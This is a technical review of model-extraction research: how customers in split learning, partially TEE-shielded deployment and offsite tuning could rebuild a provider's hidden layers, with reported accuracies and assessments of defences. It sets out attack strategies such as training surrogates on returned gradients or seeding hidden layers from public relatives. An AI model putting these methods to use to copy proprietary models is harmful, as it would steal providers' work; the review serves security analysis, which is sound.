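The main target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 91.89% of the validation images correctly. In the fine-tuning test, the provider's layers gave consistent gradients throughout. The customer could make 100,000 gradient queries, as many as an honest customer would send in two passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For Train-ME and SoftTrain-ME, the customer had 1,000 of those images. As a baseline, Li and colleagues trained an entire VGG-11 from scratch on the same 1,000 images, and it reached 49.64% accuracy.

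| Attack | Customer's data | Accuracy, 2 hidden layers | Accuracy, 5 hidden | Accuracy, 8 hidden | Fidelity, 5 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | None | 91.64% | 83.46% | 35.48% | 86.32% |
| GAN-ME | None | 91.86% | 84.93% | 18.82% | 87.49% |
| GM-ME | Similar images | 92.02% | 80.28% | 12.45% | 84.33% |
| Train-ME | 1,000 training images | 92.05% | 90.82% | 70.28% | 94.84% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 1,000 training images | 91.99% | 90.48% | 71.32% | 94.67% |

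With two hidden layers, every copy was about as accurate as the original. With five, the copies were 80% to 91% accurate. With eight, accuracy ranged from 12% to 71%, and gradient matching did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The attacks that depend on gradients also need many of them. When Li and colleagues cut the budget to 10,000 queries with five hidden layers, accuracy fell to 65.77% for gradient matching and 76.67% for Craft-ME.

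None of this took much computing power. With eight hidden layers, Train-ME took a little over five minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Gradient matching was the slowest, at about an hour and a half, because it has to differentiate the gradients themselves.

The copies were also useful for attacking the original. Li and colleagues altered images so that a Train-ME copy would give a particular wrong answer, then ran the provider's model on them. The attack succeeded every time with five hidden layers and 34.2% of the time with eight.

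### How much the customer already holds

Train-ME and the baseline use the same 1,000 images and no gradients, but Train-ME starts with the customer's share of the trained model. That raised accuracy by 41 percentage points with five hidden layers and by about 21 with eight. Adding gradients through SoftTrain-ME lowered accuracy by 0.3 points with five hidden layers and raised it by one point with eight. Most of the leak in this experiment therefore came from layers the provider had deliberately handed over, and restricting gradients wouldn't have stopped it.

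A likely reason is that the customer's six layers already turn a photograph into features that make the ten classes easy to tell apart, so a little data is enough to learn the rest. The new layers don't have to resemble the provider's. Train-ME still reached at least 90.10% when Li and colleagues used surrogates with one layer more or fewer than the hidden section, or with layers twice or half as wide. Gradient matching fell below 20%, so it depends on knowing the architecture.

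Gradients made more difference on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. With five hidden layers, SoftTrain-ME reached 74.46%, almost the same as the original model's 74.62%, while Train-ME reached 67.70%. Gradients also matter to a customer who has no suitable images.

However, Train-ME took its images from the data used to train the provider's model on the same task, an advantage that a fine-tuning customer would often lack. A company that fine-tunes a general language model on its contracts has those contracts but not the provider's training text. The closest it could get to Train-ME's result would be a copy that handles contracts well but may be poor at everything else.

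### Frozen layers and changing ones

As with exact recovery, frozen provider layers help the attacker, because the attacker can then combine gradients from the whole session. If the layers are changing quickly, the same image produces a very different gradient a few epochs later (an epoch is one pass through the training data). An image that the attacker made with Craft-ME to have a low loss may have a high loss by the end of training.

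Li and colleagues measured the effect by having ten customers train VGG-11 from scratch. The attacker waited until epoch 160 of 200, when the weights were changing more slowly. With five hidden layers, Craft-ME still fell from 83% to 36%, and gradient matching fell from 80% to 12%. Train-ME, now with 5,000 images, reached 89.86%, since it doesn't depend on the provider's gradients. The attacks that sent noise or false labels also lowered the target model's accuracy by two to three points.

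Fine-tuning is usually closer to the frozen case. For instance, *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a protocol in which the provider's middle blocks stay frozen and only the customer's blocks at each end change. A customer trying to steal those middle blocks would get consistent gradients throughout the session.

Training the hidden layers isn't a dependable defence either. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *EMGAN*, a paper from the 2024 AAAI conference by an overlapping group, designed an attack for models that are still changing. It makes three changes to GAN-ME:

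1. The customer trains its surrogate from the first epoch instead of waiting until the provider's model is nearly finished.
2. It rotates among ten generators, because a single generator tends to produce almost identical images for each label.
3. It blends generated images with each other, or with real ones if it has any, and sends the blends to the provider. The returned gradients train the generators to keep the blends recognizable to the provider's model.

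With five hidden layers of VGG-11 and no real data, EMGAN produced a copy with 81.25% accuracy, compared with 45.45% for GAN-ME and 89.18% for the original model. Starting early accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy to 74.06% on its own. In this attack, the surrogate learned more slowly from changing gradients than from consistent ones but ended up more accurate, which Li and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of generated images.

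With 50 real images, EMGAN reached 83.65% and Train-ME 71.71%. With 200 images, the gap narrowed, with EMGAN at 85.85% and Train-ME at 83.35%, so the provider's gradients help most when a customer has very little data. Using real images could also make EMGAN do worse. When each customer had only two of the ten classes, the version with 50 real images reached 19.49%, while the version without data reached 65.47%.

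### Harder tasks and other networks

The attacks did worse on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the original VGG-11 was right 68.64% of the time. Gradient matching reached 68.4% with three hidden layers, but only 57.87% with four and 1.28% with five. Train-ME, with 1,000 images and five hidden layers, ended more than 20 points below the original. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Li and colleagues attacked the MobileNetV2 classifier using 2% or 20% of the training data and reported a gap of about 10 points even with two hidden layers. The EMGAN paper also lists large numbers of classes and of hidden layers as weaknesses of its attack.

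The type of network matters too. Train-ME was much less effective against ResNet-20 than against VGG-11, even though the provider hid a similar proportion of each. But on CIFAR-10, gradient matching produced a copy of MobileNetV2 with 91.86% accuracy, compared with 93.82% for the original, even though the provider hid five blocks and the customer had none of the original training images. The number of hidden layers is therefore only a rough guide to safety. ResNets, like transformers, have residual connections, but the experiments didn't test whether these made ResNet-20 harder to copy.

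### Model secrecy against data privacy

A provider could respond by hiding more layers, but the customer's activations would then pass through fewer layers before reaching the provider and would reveal more about the customer's data. Li and colleagues measured this by training a decoder to reconstruct the customer's images from its activations. A lower reconstruction error means less privacy. Hiding five layers instead of four reduced the error by nearly half, from 0.0217 to 0.0114, but reduced the accuracy of the Train-ME copy by less than one point, from 91.02% to 90.23%.

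The EMGAN experiments handle this trade-off by giving the customer the fewest layers that keep the reconstruction error above 0.025. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, this rule gives the customer six layers and leaves five hidden, which is few enough for EMGAN to work.

The balance may be different for language models. Liu and colleagues note that residual connections help preserve information about the input deep inside a transformer. The provider also knows the original weights of the customer's layers, because it supplied them. Giving the customer more layers may therefore protect privacy less than it does with images, which would give the provider less reason to do it. This is only an inference, and the image experiments can't confirm or refute it.

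Li and colleagues also tested a defence that doesn't move the cut point. L1 regularization penalizes large weights in the customer's layers during training, which makes the features they extract less useful to a thief. With five hidden layers, the mildest setting lowered the original's accuracy from 91.71% to 90.43% and the copy's from 90.23% to 87.45%. The strongest setting lowered them to 85.00% and 76.45%. This widened the gap between the original and the copy from 1.5 points to 8.6, but the original lost 6.7 points of accuracy. With four hidden layers, the strongest setting lowered the original's accuracy by 8.5 points and left the copy only 2.4 points behind. A provider that has already trained a large model would also have to change the layers it gives to customers, which could be expensive.

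The EMGAN paper proposes withholding gradients from customers whose loss is much lower than average, since the attack produces images with a low loss. This reduced the copy made without data from 81% to 38%, and the one made with a little real data to 75%. The defence stops working when honest customers also have little data, because their losses resemble the attacker's. It would be hard to apply to a fine-tuning session with a single customer, which has no average to compare against, and it would do nothing against Train-ME.

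### What researchers have tested on language models

Recent surveys of split learning focus much more on protecting the customer than the provider. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation. It includes "functionality stealing", but this means imitating the customer's layers to reconstruct the customer's data. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, which is specifically about language models, discusses customers who poison the training or plant backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). It has no category for customers who copy the provider's layers, and it cites neither of the two extraction papers above. In the model-stealing attacks it describes, such as UnSplit, the provider steals the customer's layers.

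The main benchmark, *VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), also focuses on attacks by the provider. It supports 16 types of language model and tests five attacks and nine defences. The goal of every attack is to recover the customer's text or labels.

Newer proposals mostly keep this assumption. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) considers a provider that follows the protocol but records everything it receives. *FedSEA-LLaMA* (2025) includes a malicious customer, but that customer helps the provider reconstruct other customers' data. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* gives protecting proprietary weights as one reason to split a model, yet the provider is its only adversary. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025) cites EMGAN and is closer to the provider's concerns, but a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model's owner,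 helps prove a theft after it has happened.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on a language model, in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. In their setup, volunteers train a model together, each holding one group of layers. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every group. To prevent this, the system regularly applies a random matrix to the weights on one side of each boundary between groups and its inverse to the weights on the other. The two cancel out, so the model works as before, but groups collected at different times don't work together.

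Long and colleagues joined mismatched layers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The result had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as a model with random weights. Lowering it to 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. They also describe an attack that needs much less computation. An attacker who has the activations for the same input at both times can solve a set of linear equations for the missing matrix. They argue that this attack is impractical and easy to prevent.

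The 60% figure doesn't apply to a split fine-tuning customer. Long and colleagues' attacker had all the weights in scrambled form, whereas the customer has none of the middle layers' weights. But the customer can send any activations to the intact middle section and see what it returns, and the training that repaired the mismatched model didn't use that kind of information.

The research lacks an experiment in which a customer holds the first and last blocks of a language model, collects the activations and gradients that cross the cut points, and uses them to train a replacement for the provider's middle blocks. The image results are a poor guide to how well this would work, because some differences would make copying easier and others harder. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* uses a LLaMA2-7B set-up in which the provider hides 28 of 32 blocks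 (88%). The hardest VGG-11 test hid eight of 11 layers (73%), and the best copy was 20 points less accurate than the original. Researchers have tried to rebuild hidden parts of language models when most layers are public, as the next section explains, but that leaves far less to reconstruct.

However, the language-model customer would see much more than Li and colleagues' attacker, who got no predictions. In the three-part arrangement, the customer could train a surrogate directly on the hidden section's outputs, without needing gradients.

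A convincing test could start with a frozen open model such as LLaMA2-7B and give the customer a realistic amount of text. It would need to compare the customer's surrogate with two others, one that has the same text and end blocks but no responses from the provider, and one that has only the text. The difference between the customer's surrogate and the first would show how much the customer learns from the provider's responses, and the difference between the first and the second would show how much it gains from the end blocks it already holds. The test would also have to include text unrelated to the customer's task, since a surrogate trained on contracts could match the provider's model on contracts and still lack most of that model's other abilities.

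## If most layers are released, can the few hidden ones be rebuilt?

The hidden layers can often be rebuilt, depending on which layers the provider hides and whether a closely related model is already public. When researchers hid only the last layer of open language models, a trained replacement restored about three quarters or more of the original's performance. When they hid one or two layers near the input, the copies were useless, but those attacks used little data and started from random weights. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, an attacker can start from the public version's weights, and most of the tested protections then fail.

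### Random layers in the gap

When customers need to run a model on their own machines, the provider can keep a few layers in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that the machine's owner can't look into. The other layers run on an ordinary graphics card, where the customer can read and fine-tune them. Putting the whole model in a TEE would be safer, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) notes that this can make the model about 50 times slower.

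Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested whether an attacker could rebuild the layers inside the TEE. Their attacker can read the exposed weights and knows the architecture of the hidden layers. It can also query the model and record both the final answers and the vectors that come out of the hidden layers. It fills the gap with randomly initialized layers of the same shape, then trains them in one of three ways:

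- FT-all trains the new layers and the exposed ones together on the full model's answers.
- FT-closed uses the same answers but trains only the new layers.
- SEM trains the new layers to reproduce the vectors that come out of the hidden ones, and doesn't involve the exposed layers at all.

In most tests the attacker had 51,000 examples. Half came from practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and half from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. Huang and colleagues measured success with the distillation ratio:

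*R* = (copy's average score) / (original's average score)

The table gives the ratio of the copy's score to the original's after the FT-all attack, averaged across benchmarks for reasoning, reading, general knowledge, code and maths. If the original scores 80% on a benchmark and the copy scores 60%, the ratio is 75%.

| Original model | Last layer hidden (DarkneTZ) | One or two bottom layers hidden (SOLID) | All but six bottom layers hidden (SAP) | Everything hidden |
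|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.3% | 22.4% |

DarkneTZ is an older defence that protects only the end of the network. SOLID, Huang and colleagues' own proposal, hides as few bottom layers as it can. In these tests it hid one layer of each 7B model and two layers of the others. An attacker could recover 22% to 25% of the original model's performance under SOLID, about the same as when every layer was hidden, and 74% to 89% under DarkneTZ.

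The other two attacks gave almost the same results on Llama2-70B. FT-closed reached 78.1% against DarkneTZ and 22.6% against SOLID, and SEM reached 77.4% and 22.4%. More data helped only against DarkneTZ. With 500,000 examples, the ratio for Llama2-7B rose to 96.9% with the last layer hidden but only to 25.8% with the first layer hidden.

Hiding only the first layer barely affected honest customers' fine-tuning results. After fine-tuning on maths, Llama2-7B scored 28.96% with its first layer hidden and 29.34% with every layer open. Hiding five layers lowered the score to about 21%, so the provider has a reason to hide as few layers as possible.

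### The transition layer

Huang and colleagues also hid a single layer of Llama2-7B at different depths. When the hidden layer was any of about the first 14 of 32, the copy did no better than if the provider had hidden everything, scoring about 31% of the original's score. The copy improved steadily when the hidden layer was later, reaching 37% at layer 16, 51% at layer 20, 69% at layer 24 and 86% at layer 30. Each percentage is the copy's average score divided by the original's, rather than an average of individual ratios.

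They explain this pattern with a theorem about a simplified transformer. This transformer has infinitely many attention-only layers, and the provider hides exactly one. The theorem also assumes that the weights are limited in size and that the replacement layer's weights have some randomness.

Each layer in this model adds a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors to each token's vector. If all the tokens had the same vector, this would double it. The differences between tokens grow more slowly, by a factor of at most 1 + *β*, where *β* is less than 1. After enough layers, the differences are tiny compared with what the tokens have in common. The vectors at every position are then practically the same, so they no longer distinguish one word from another.

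A model avoids this collapse if the common part is exactly zero. An imperfect replacement layer almost certainly makes it nonzero, and this error doubles in each later layer. If *β* is 0.5, the differences grow by a factor of 1.5 in every layer of the network, including those before the replacement. The error therefore outgrows them only if more than 58.5% of the network comes after the replacement, because 2^0.585 ≈ 1.5. This puts the transition layer 41.5% of the way up, or around layer 13 in a network of 32. Hiding a layer below that point makes the copy collapse, while hiding one above it may not.

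The theorem only weakly supports the defence. The same equations imply that the original model would also collapse on almost any input, because the common part is rarely exactly zero. So the collapse can't explain why the copy fails while the original works. The simplified model also leaves out feed-forward blocks.

The experiments are better evidence, but the transition occurs at a different point in each model. In Mistral-7B, it occurred at layer 24. In Phi-2, hiding the first two layers held the copy to 29% of the original's score, but hiding the next two let it reach 56%. In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, hiding middle layers worked best. A provider would have to test its own model before deciding which layers to hide.

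### What a ratio of 22% means

A copy that has learned nothing still gets a distillation ratio above zero, because it can guess on multiple-choice questions. Each question in PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, has two answer choices. Llama2-70B scores 80.69% on it, so random guessing would give a ratio of 50 / 80.69 = 62%. The scores below come from an experiment that hid two of the model's 80 layers, at either the top or the bottom.

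| Benchmark | Original | Copy, top two hidden | Copy, bottom two hidden | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two choices) | 80.69 | 79.05 | 50.49 | 50 |
| ARC-easy (four choices) | 80.35 | 76.30 | 25.63 | About 25 |
| MMLU (four choices) | 63.09 | 63.61 | 23.22 | 25 |
| TriviaQA (written answers) | 73.47 | 52.67 | 0.00 | About 0 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 53.15 | 27.75 | 0.01 | About 0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.00 | 13.41 | 0.00 | 0 |

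With the bottom layers hidden, the copy did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice tests and failed almost every task that required a written answer. The floor of about 22% therefore means the attacker recovered essentially nothing, which makes SOLID look better than the ratio suggests. Hiding the top layers also protected the model more than the average implies, because the resulting copy matched the original on multiple-choice tests but solved only about half as many maths and programming problems.

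Scores at chance also can't show whether an attack was making progress, because a language model can get much better at predicting text before it solves a single maths problem. The copy's loss on ordinary text would show whether the larger datasets had brought it closer to the original.

The claim that SOLID is about as secure as hiding everything also rests on a comparison with an attack that was bound to fail. In the fully hidden case, the attacker trained an entire network from random weights on 51,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each. The total is at most about 26 million tokens, far too few to train a language model. A real thief with no access to the weights would more likely fine-tune an existing open model on the victim's answers.

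The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much of Llama2-70B was hidden, with 1.25% of the parameters in the text and 2.5% in the results table. The table is probably right, because SOLID's detailed scores are identical to those from the experiment that hid the bottom two of the model's 80 layers, which is 2.5%.

### Why a stronger attack might work

SOLID chooses how many layers to hide without running an attack. It replaces the hidden layers with random ones, measures the model's loss before any training, and hides more layers until the loss is within 5% of a completely random network's. For Llama2-7B, randomizing only the first layer gave a loss of 11.11, compared with 11.19 for randomizing every layer.

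This measure predicted the attacks' results very well. Its correlation with the average distillation ratio was −0.98 across different choices of hidden layers in Llama2-7B. The outcome therefore depended closely on how badly the random layers disrupted the model before training.

But an attacker doesn't have to start with random layers. It could leave the hidden layer out or replace it with a copy of a neighboring layer. The emulators used in offsite tuning work because a model can remain useful with some of its middle layers missing. Skipping the first layer might do more damage, so a provider that hides a middle layer may be more vulnerable to this approach than one that hides the first. All three attacks in the paper start from random layers, so its results don't show how well these alternatives would work.

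The SEM result is also surprisingly poor. To copy the first layer of Llama2-7B, the attacker has to fit about 200 million weights and can see both the layer's inputs and its outputs. By the count used earlier for exact recovery, the minimum is 200 million / 4,096, or about 49,000 vectors. The attacker had 51,000 examples, each containing many tokens, so it probably had far more than the minimum. Its copy still scored at chance, which suggests that the training method was the problem. Other researchers have since copied isolated feed-forward blocks closely, though with inputs they could choose freely. A provider therefore can't safely assume that one hidden layer will withstand an attacker that concentrates on it.

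### The test closest to split fine-tuning

To test SAP, Shen and colleagues' split-and-privatize method, Huang and colleagues exposed the bottom six layers and hid the remaining 26 in Llama2-7B and 74 in Llama2-70B. They also added random noise to the logits. Of the arrangements they tested, this is the most like real split fine-tuning.

The copies scored 21.8% to 24.4%, about the same as with everything hidden. In the SEM version of the attack, the attacker trained on the sixth layer's activations and the final logits. This gave the attacker the hidden section's input and a noisy version of the whole model's output, but the copy still scored only 22.3% on Llama2-70B.

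This is some evidence that a customer can't easily rebuild most of a language model from ordinary training data. It is consistent with Li and colleagues' image experiments, in which copies became much worse as the provider hid more layers. But the attack used neither gradients nor specially chosen activations, and a split fine-tuning customer might have both. In the three-part arrangement, the customer would also have less to rebuild. Huang and colleagues tested larger datasets against SOLID and DarkneTZ but reported no such test for SAP.

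### When a public relative exists

Many companies build their models by fine-tuning an open one that anyone can download. An attacker can then replace the hidden layers with the open model's corresponding layers, which are closely similar.

This applies to some of Huang and colleagues' own targets. They attacked the chat versions of Llama2, which Meta fine-tuned from base models that it also released. An attacker could have used the base model's first layers in place of the hidden ones. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the result might have worked fairly well before any further training. The attacks in the paper don't use this option, so SOLID's results apply only to a model with no closely related public model.

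Researchers had already copied whole models by starting from public ones. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) describes an attack on services built by fine-tuning BERT, a language model that Google had released. The attacker queried a service and fine-tuned the public BERT on its answers. When the attacker made as many queries as the service had training examples, the copies were highly accurate.

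Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, studied models in which only the last layer is private. The other layers form a public encoder, which turns text into a vector. If the provider left the encoder frozen, an attacker could make a high-fidelity copy of the model with a small number of ordinary queries, which the provider couldn't distinguish from normal use. The attacker can compute the encoder's output for any text, so the only unknown is the last layer, which is linear and can be solved for much as described earlier.

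If the provider had also fine-tuned the encoder, the attacker no longer knew the exact inputs to the last layer. In that case, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues combined algebra with ordinary training on the model's answers. This worked better than the best existing attack based on training alone and needed no extra queries.

### Partly hidden image models

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test on image classifiers designed to run on phones and other devices. They reviewed proposed ways to divide a network between a TEE and an ordinary processor, and attacked one example of each. The target models were fine-tuned versions of public models. The attacker started from the public model, copied in every exposed weight, and trained the result on the target's predicted labels, the only outputs available. The attacker could make fewer than 1% as many queries as there were training images, or fewer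 than 500 for CIFAR-10.

The table gives the accuracy of the copies for ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. It also gives the average accuracy over three networks and four datasets, as a multiple of the accuracy reached when the provider hid everything.

| Defence | What the TEE protects | Copy's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Average, relative to hiding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28× |
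| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.55% | 3.92× |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.94% | 4.03× |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 3.91× |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | 92.61% | 3.76× |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear layers, with the others scrambled | 91.58% | 4.28× |
| Full protection | Everything | 19.88% | 1.00× |

None of the five defences came close to full protection. Serdab, like SOLID, hides the layers nearest the input, but on average it did slightly worse than hiding the last layer. The two studies differ in several ways, including the type and size of the networks, but a likely reason for the disagreement is that Zhang and colleagues' attacker replaced the hidden layers with layers from related public models, while Huang and colleagues' attacker used random ones.

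Hiding more layers helped, but Zhang and colleagues found no rule for how many to hide. When they hid AlexNet's layers starting from the output end, the TEE had to protect the whole network on two datasets to make the copies as poor as under full protection. On the other two, protecting 39% of the computation was enough.

They blame the usual order of work, in which developers fine-tune the whole model before deciding which layers to hide. By then, the private training has changed every layer, so the exposed layers contain much of the information that hiding the others was supposed to protect.

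Their alternative leaves the public model unchanged and keeps everything learned from private data in small added parts inside the TEE. An attacker who reads the exposed weights then finds only what was already public. Against this design, the copies averaged 1.23 times the accuracy reached under full protection, and the TEE did less than a tenth of the work that the other defences would need for the same security. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to language models by using LoRA for the private parts. The approach protects only what the developer added, so it doesn't help a provider whose base model is secret.

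### Scrambled weights

The provider can also give the customer every layer in scrambled form. It might shuffle the columns of each weight matrix, multiply them by secret numbers or add a mask. The graphics card does the heavy computation with the scrambled weights, and the TEE corrects the results, which would otherwise be useless.

Scrambling often fails when the original model was fine-tuned from a public one. The fine-tuned weight matrices still closely resemble the public ones, so an attacker can match the scrambled columns to their public counterparts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker recovered 95% of ShadowNet's scrambled weights. Altering only a few weights has a different weakness. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) note in *MirageNet* that one such defence changes just 0.002% of the weights, and that the changed values can stand out when an attacker sorts all the weights by size.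 The attacker then has to relearn only the changed weights.

Newer defences combine several kinds of scrambling and change the secret regularly. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that many of these defences are variations on four basic operations. They then attacked five published methods and a sixth that combines all four operations. The target models were classifiers fine-tuned from four public models, the largest being Qwen2.5-1.5B.

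| What the attacker had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The unscrambled model | 91.1% |
| Scrambled weights, after the attack | 90.0% to 90.6% |
| Only the public model and a little task data | 62.5% |
| Scrambled weights, used as they were | 39.6% to 41.1% |

The attack almost completely undid all six methods, using task data amounting to no more than 1% of the original training set. Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger form of scrambling that mixes columns together, and it reduced the copies to an average of 62.2%. But they tested it only against the attack they had designed for the older methods, and they don't claim it would stop an attacker who adapted to it.

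These results are for models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, on classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The attacker has to recover only the difference between the public model and the fine-tuned one, which may be small for such a narrow task. A company that trained an open model much further on private data would have more to protect, and the public version would be a less accurate guide to the hidden layers.

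A secret model with no public relative isn't necessarily safe either. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) breaks a scrambling method without using a public model. The method adds random noise to hide the data it sends to the graphics card. Generating fresh noise each time made LLaMA-3 8B 37 to 55 times slower, so a practical system would probably make its noise by combining a few stored vectors. Reusing those vectors lets an attacker solve for the secret exactly.

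In simulations of the method, recovering one layer's secret took about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1. At that rate, recovering all 32 layers of the 8B model would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, the same as the original, and ran 13 times faster than the protected version because it no longer needed the TEE.

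A split fine-tuning customer couldn't use these attacks on scrambled weights, because the provider's middle layers never leave its machines in any form. But a related public model could still help. If the provider's model were a fine-tuned Llama, for example, the customer could put the public Llama's middle blocks between its own first and last blocks, then train them to match the activations the provider returns. The customer would start with a working model and only have to learn what the provider had changed. None of these papers tests this attack in a split fine-tuning session, and it would be much less useful against a provider that had trained its model from scratch and never released a version of it.

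## What does an offsite-tuning emulator disclose by itself?

An emulator discloses much of the provider's model before anyone attacks it. In one of the main tests by Xiao and colleagues, the customer received 22 of the model's 32 layers unchanged. Later designs shrink the model in other ways, but two of them still give the customer more than half of the weights in its layers. Their designers judge privacy by how poorly the emulator performs, which shows whether a customer could use it as it stands but not how much of the original it contains.

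### Which layers the provider sends

The provider first sets aside the trainable layers, usually the two nearest the input and the two nearest the output. Xiao and colleagues found that this worked much better than training the same number of layers at one end only. The provider then numbers the *m* layers in the middle from 0 to *m* − 1 and keeps *k* of them at roughly even spacing. The positions of the kept layers are

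*iⱼ* = ⌊*j* × (*m* − 1) / (*k* − 1)⌋, for *j* = 0, 1, …, *k* − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. The first and last middle layers always stay.

Xiao and colleagues kept 18 of the 28 middle layers of OPT-6.7B, an open model with 32 layers. The step is 27/17, or about 1.59, so the rule keeps middle layers 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and so on up to 27. The customer doesn't get layers 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 19, 21, 24, 27 and 29 of the whole model, counting from 1 at the input. No two of these are adjacent, so the customer has the layers on both sides of each missing layer.

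| Model | Layers in full model | Sent unchanged | Sent after distillation | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | 22 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 30 | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT2-XL | 48 | 4 | 16 | 28 |

Xiao and colleagues don't give these counts, but the counts follow from the settings they report. The BLOOM row uses their total of 30 layers. They also say the model has 16 middle layers, which must be a mistake because 30 − 4 = 26.

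Each layer of OPT-6.7B has about 200 million weights, so the ten withheld layers contain about 2 billion of the model's 6.7 billion. To compute the loss, the customer also needs the table that turns tokens into vectors and the layer that turns vectors into logits.

A provider that makes emulators of several sizes could disclose even more. Suppose one customer receives the 18-layer middle section of OPT-6.7B and another receives a 14-layer version made by the same rule. The smaller version includes six of the ten layers missing from the larger one, so if the customers pooled their layers, they would hold 28 of the model's 32. This example follows from the rule, but no experiment has tested it. A provider could avoid the problem by sending everyone the same emulator.

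### Filling the gaps with neighboring layers

Emulators work because neighboring layers often do similar things. *CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that adjacent layers in several open models had very similar activations from about the fifth layer onwards. Its method groups adjacent layers with similar activations and keeps the layer at the center of each group. It then reuses the kept layers in place of the missing ones, which restores some of the original depth without training.

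A dishonest customer could try reusing layers in any emulator with missing layers, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Before fine-tuning, reuse appeared to raise the OPT-1.3B emulator's score on SciQ from 43.3% to 84.3%, almost matching the full model's 84.4%. But on five of the eight benchmarks the scores with and without reuse are identical, and on the other three the score with reuse is within 0.1 points of the full model's. That pattern looks more like a mistake in the results table than a real effect. After fine-tuning, reuse raised the average score by only about 0.4 points.

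Similar activations also don't imply similar weights. Because of residual connections, activations may change little from one layer to the next even if the layers' weights have nothing in common. A copy of a neighboring layer might be a useful substitute for a missing layer, but it wouldn't recover the provider's weights.

### What distillation changes

If the provider can afford it, it trains the emulator to imitate the full middle section. Xiao and colleagues use the loss

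*L* = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*E*\*(*xᵢ*) − *E*(*xᵢ*)‖²

where *E* is the original middle section, *E*\* is the emulator, and *xᵢ* is the activation vector that the first trainable layers produce for the *i*-th of *N* samples. If the original turns an input into (3, 1) and the emulator turns it into (2, 1), that input adds 1 to the sum.

Training with this loss changes only the emulator. The first trainable layers just supply the inputs, and the last ones come after the point where the provider compares the two outputs. The provider also has reason not to change the trainable layers, because they must work with the original middle section when the customer returns them.

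Distillation therefore reduces how many exact weights the customer receives. With OPT-1.3B, only the four trainable layers arrive unchanged. The eight middle layers started as exact copies, but the provider then trained them on one of the 30 parts of the Pile, a large text collection. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much this training changed the weights, so the distilled layers might still be close to the originals.

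However, distillation also makes the emulator behave more like the full model. The eight layers are trained to approximate all 20 middle layers, so they carry some information about the 12 that the provider withheld. Without distillation, the tuned OPT-1.3B emulator's perplexity on WikiText was 18.44 instead of the 15.54 given earlier. For GPT2-XL, distillation lowered the perplexity from 30.48 to 17.64. It also improved the full model with the tuned layers put back, which gives a provider a reason to use it.

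### Privacy as a performance gap

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The full model with the tuned layers (the "plug-in" model) should do better than the full model did before tuning, better than the tuned emulator, and nearly as well as if the customer had fine-tuned the full model directly. They use the second condition to test privacy, and conclude that the method has protected the provider if the tuned emulator does clearly worse than the plug-in model.

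OPT-6.7B passes this test easily. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible of four endings to a passage, the tuned emulator scored 27.9% and the plug-in model scored 52.1%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the emulator was almost useless for this task, even though it gives the customer 22 of the model's 32 layers unchanged.

A model can fail completely with even more of its weights exposed, as Llama2-7B did when Huang and colleagues randomized only its first layer. Measuring privacy by performance would have given that model a very high score, although nearly all of its weights were unchanged.

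*Gecko* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run a private model without exposing it, reports a test that supports the same point. The defender hid only some of the neurons in the first two layers and exposed the rest of the network. The exposed part was too inaccurate to use on its own. But an attacker who had it and could send 5,000 queries to the original built a copy that was 43 to 44 percentage points more accurate than was possible when everything was hidden. The test didn't involve offsite-tuning, and the attacker needed queries as well as weights. An offsite-tuning customer would have both if the provider later let it query the tuned model.

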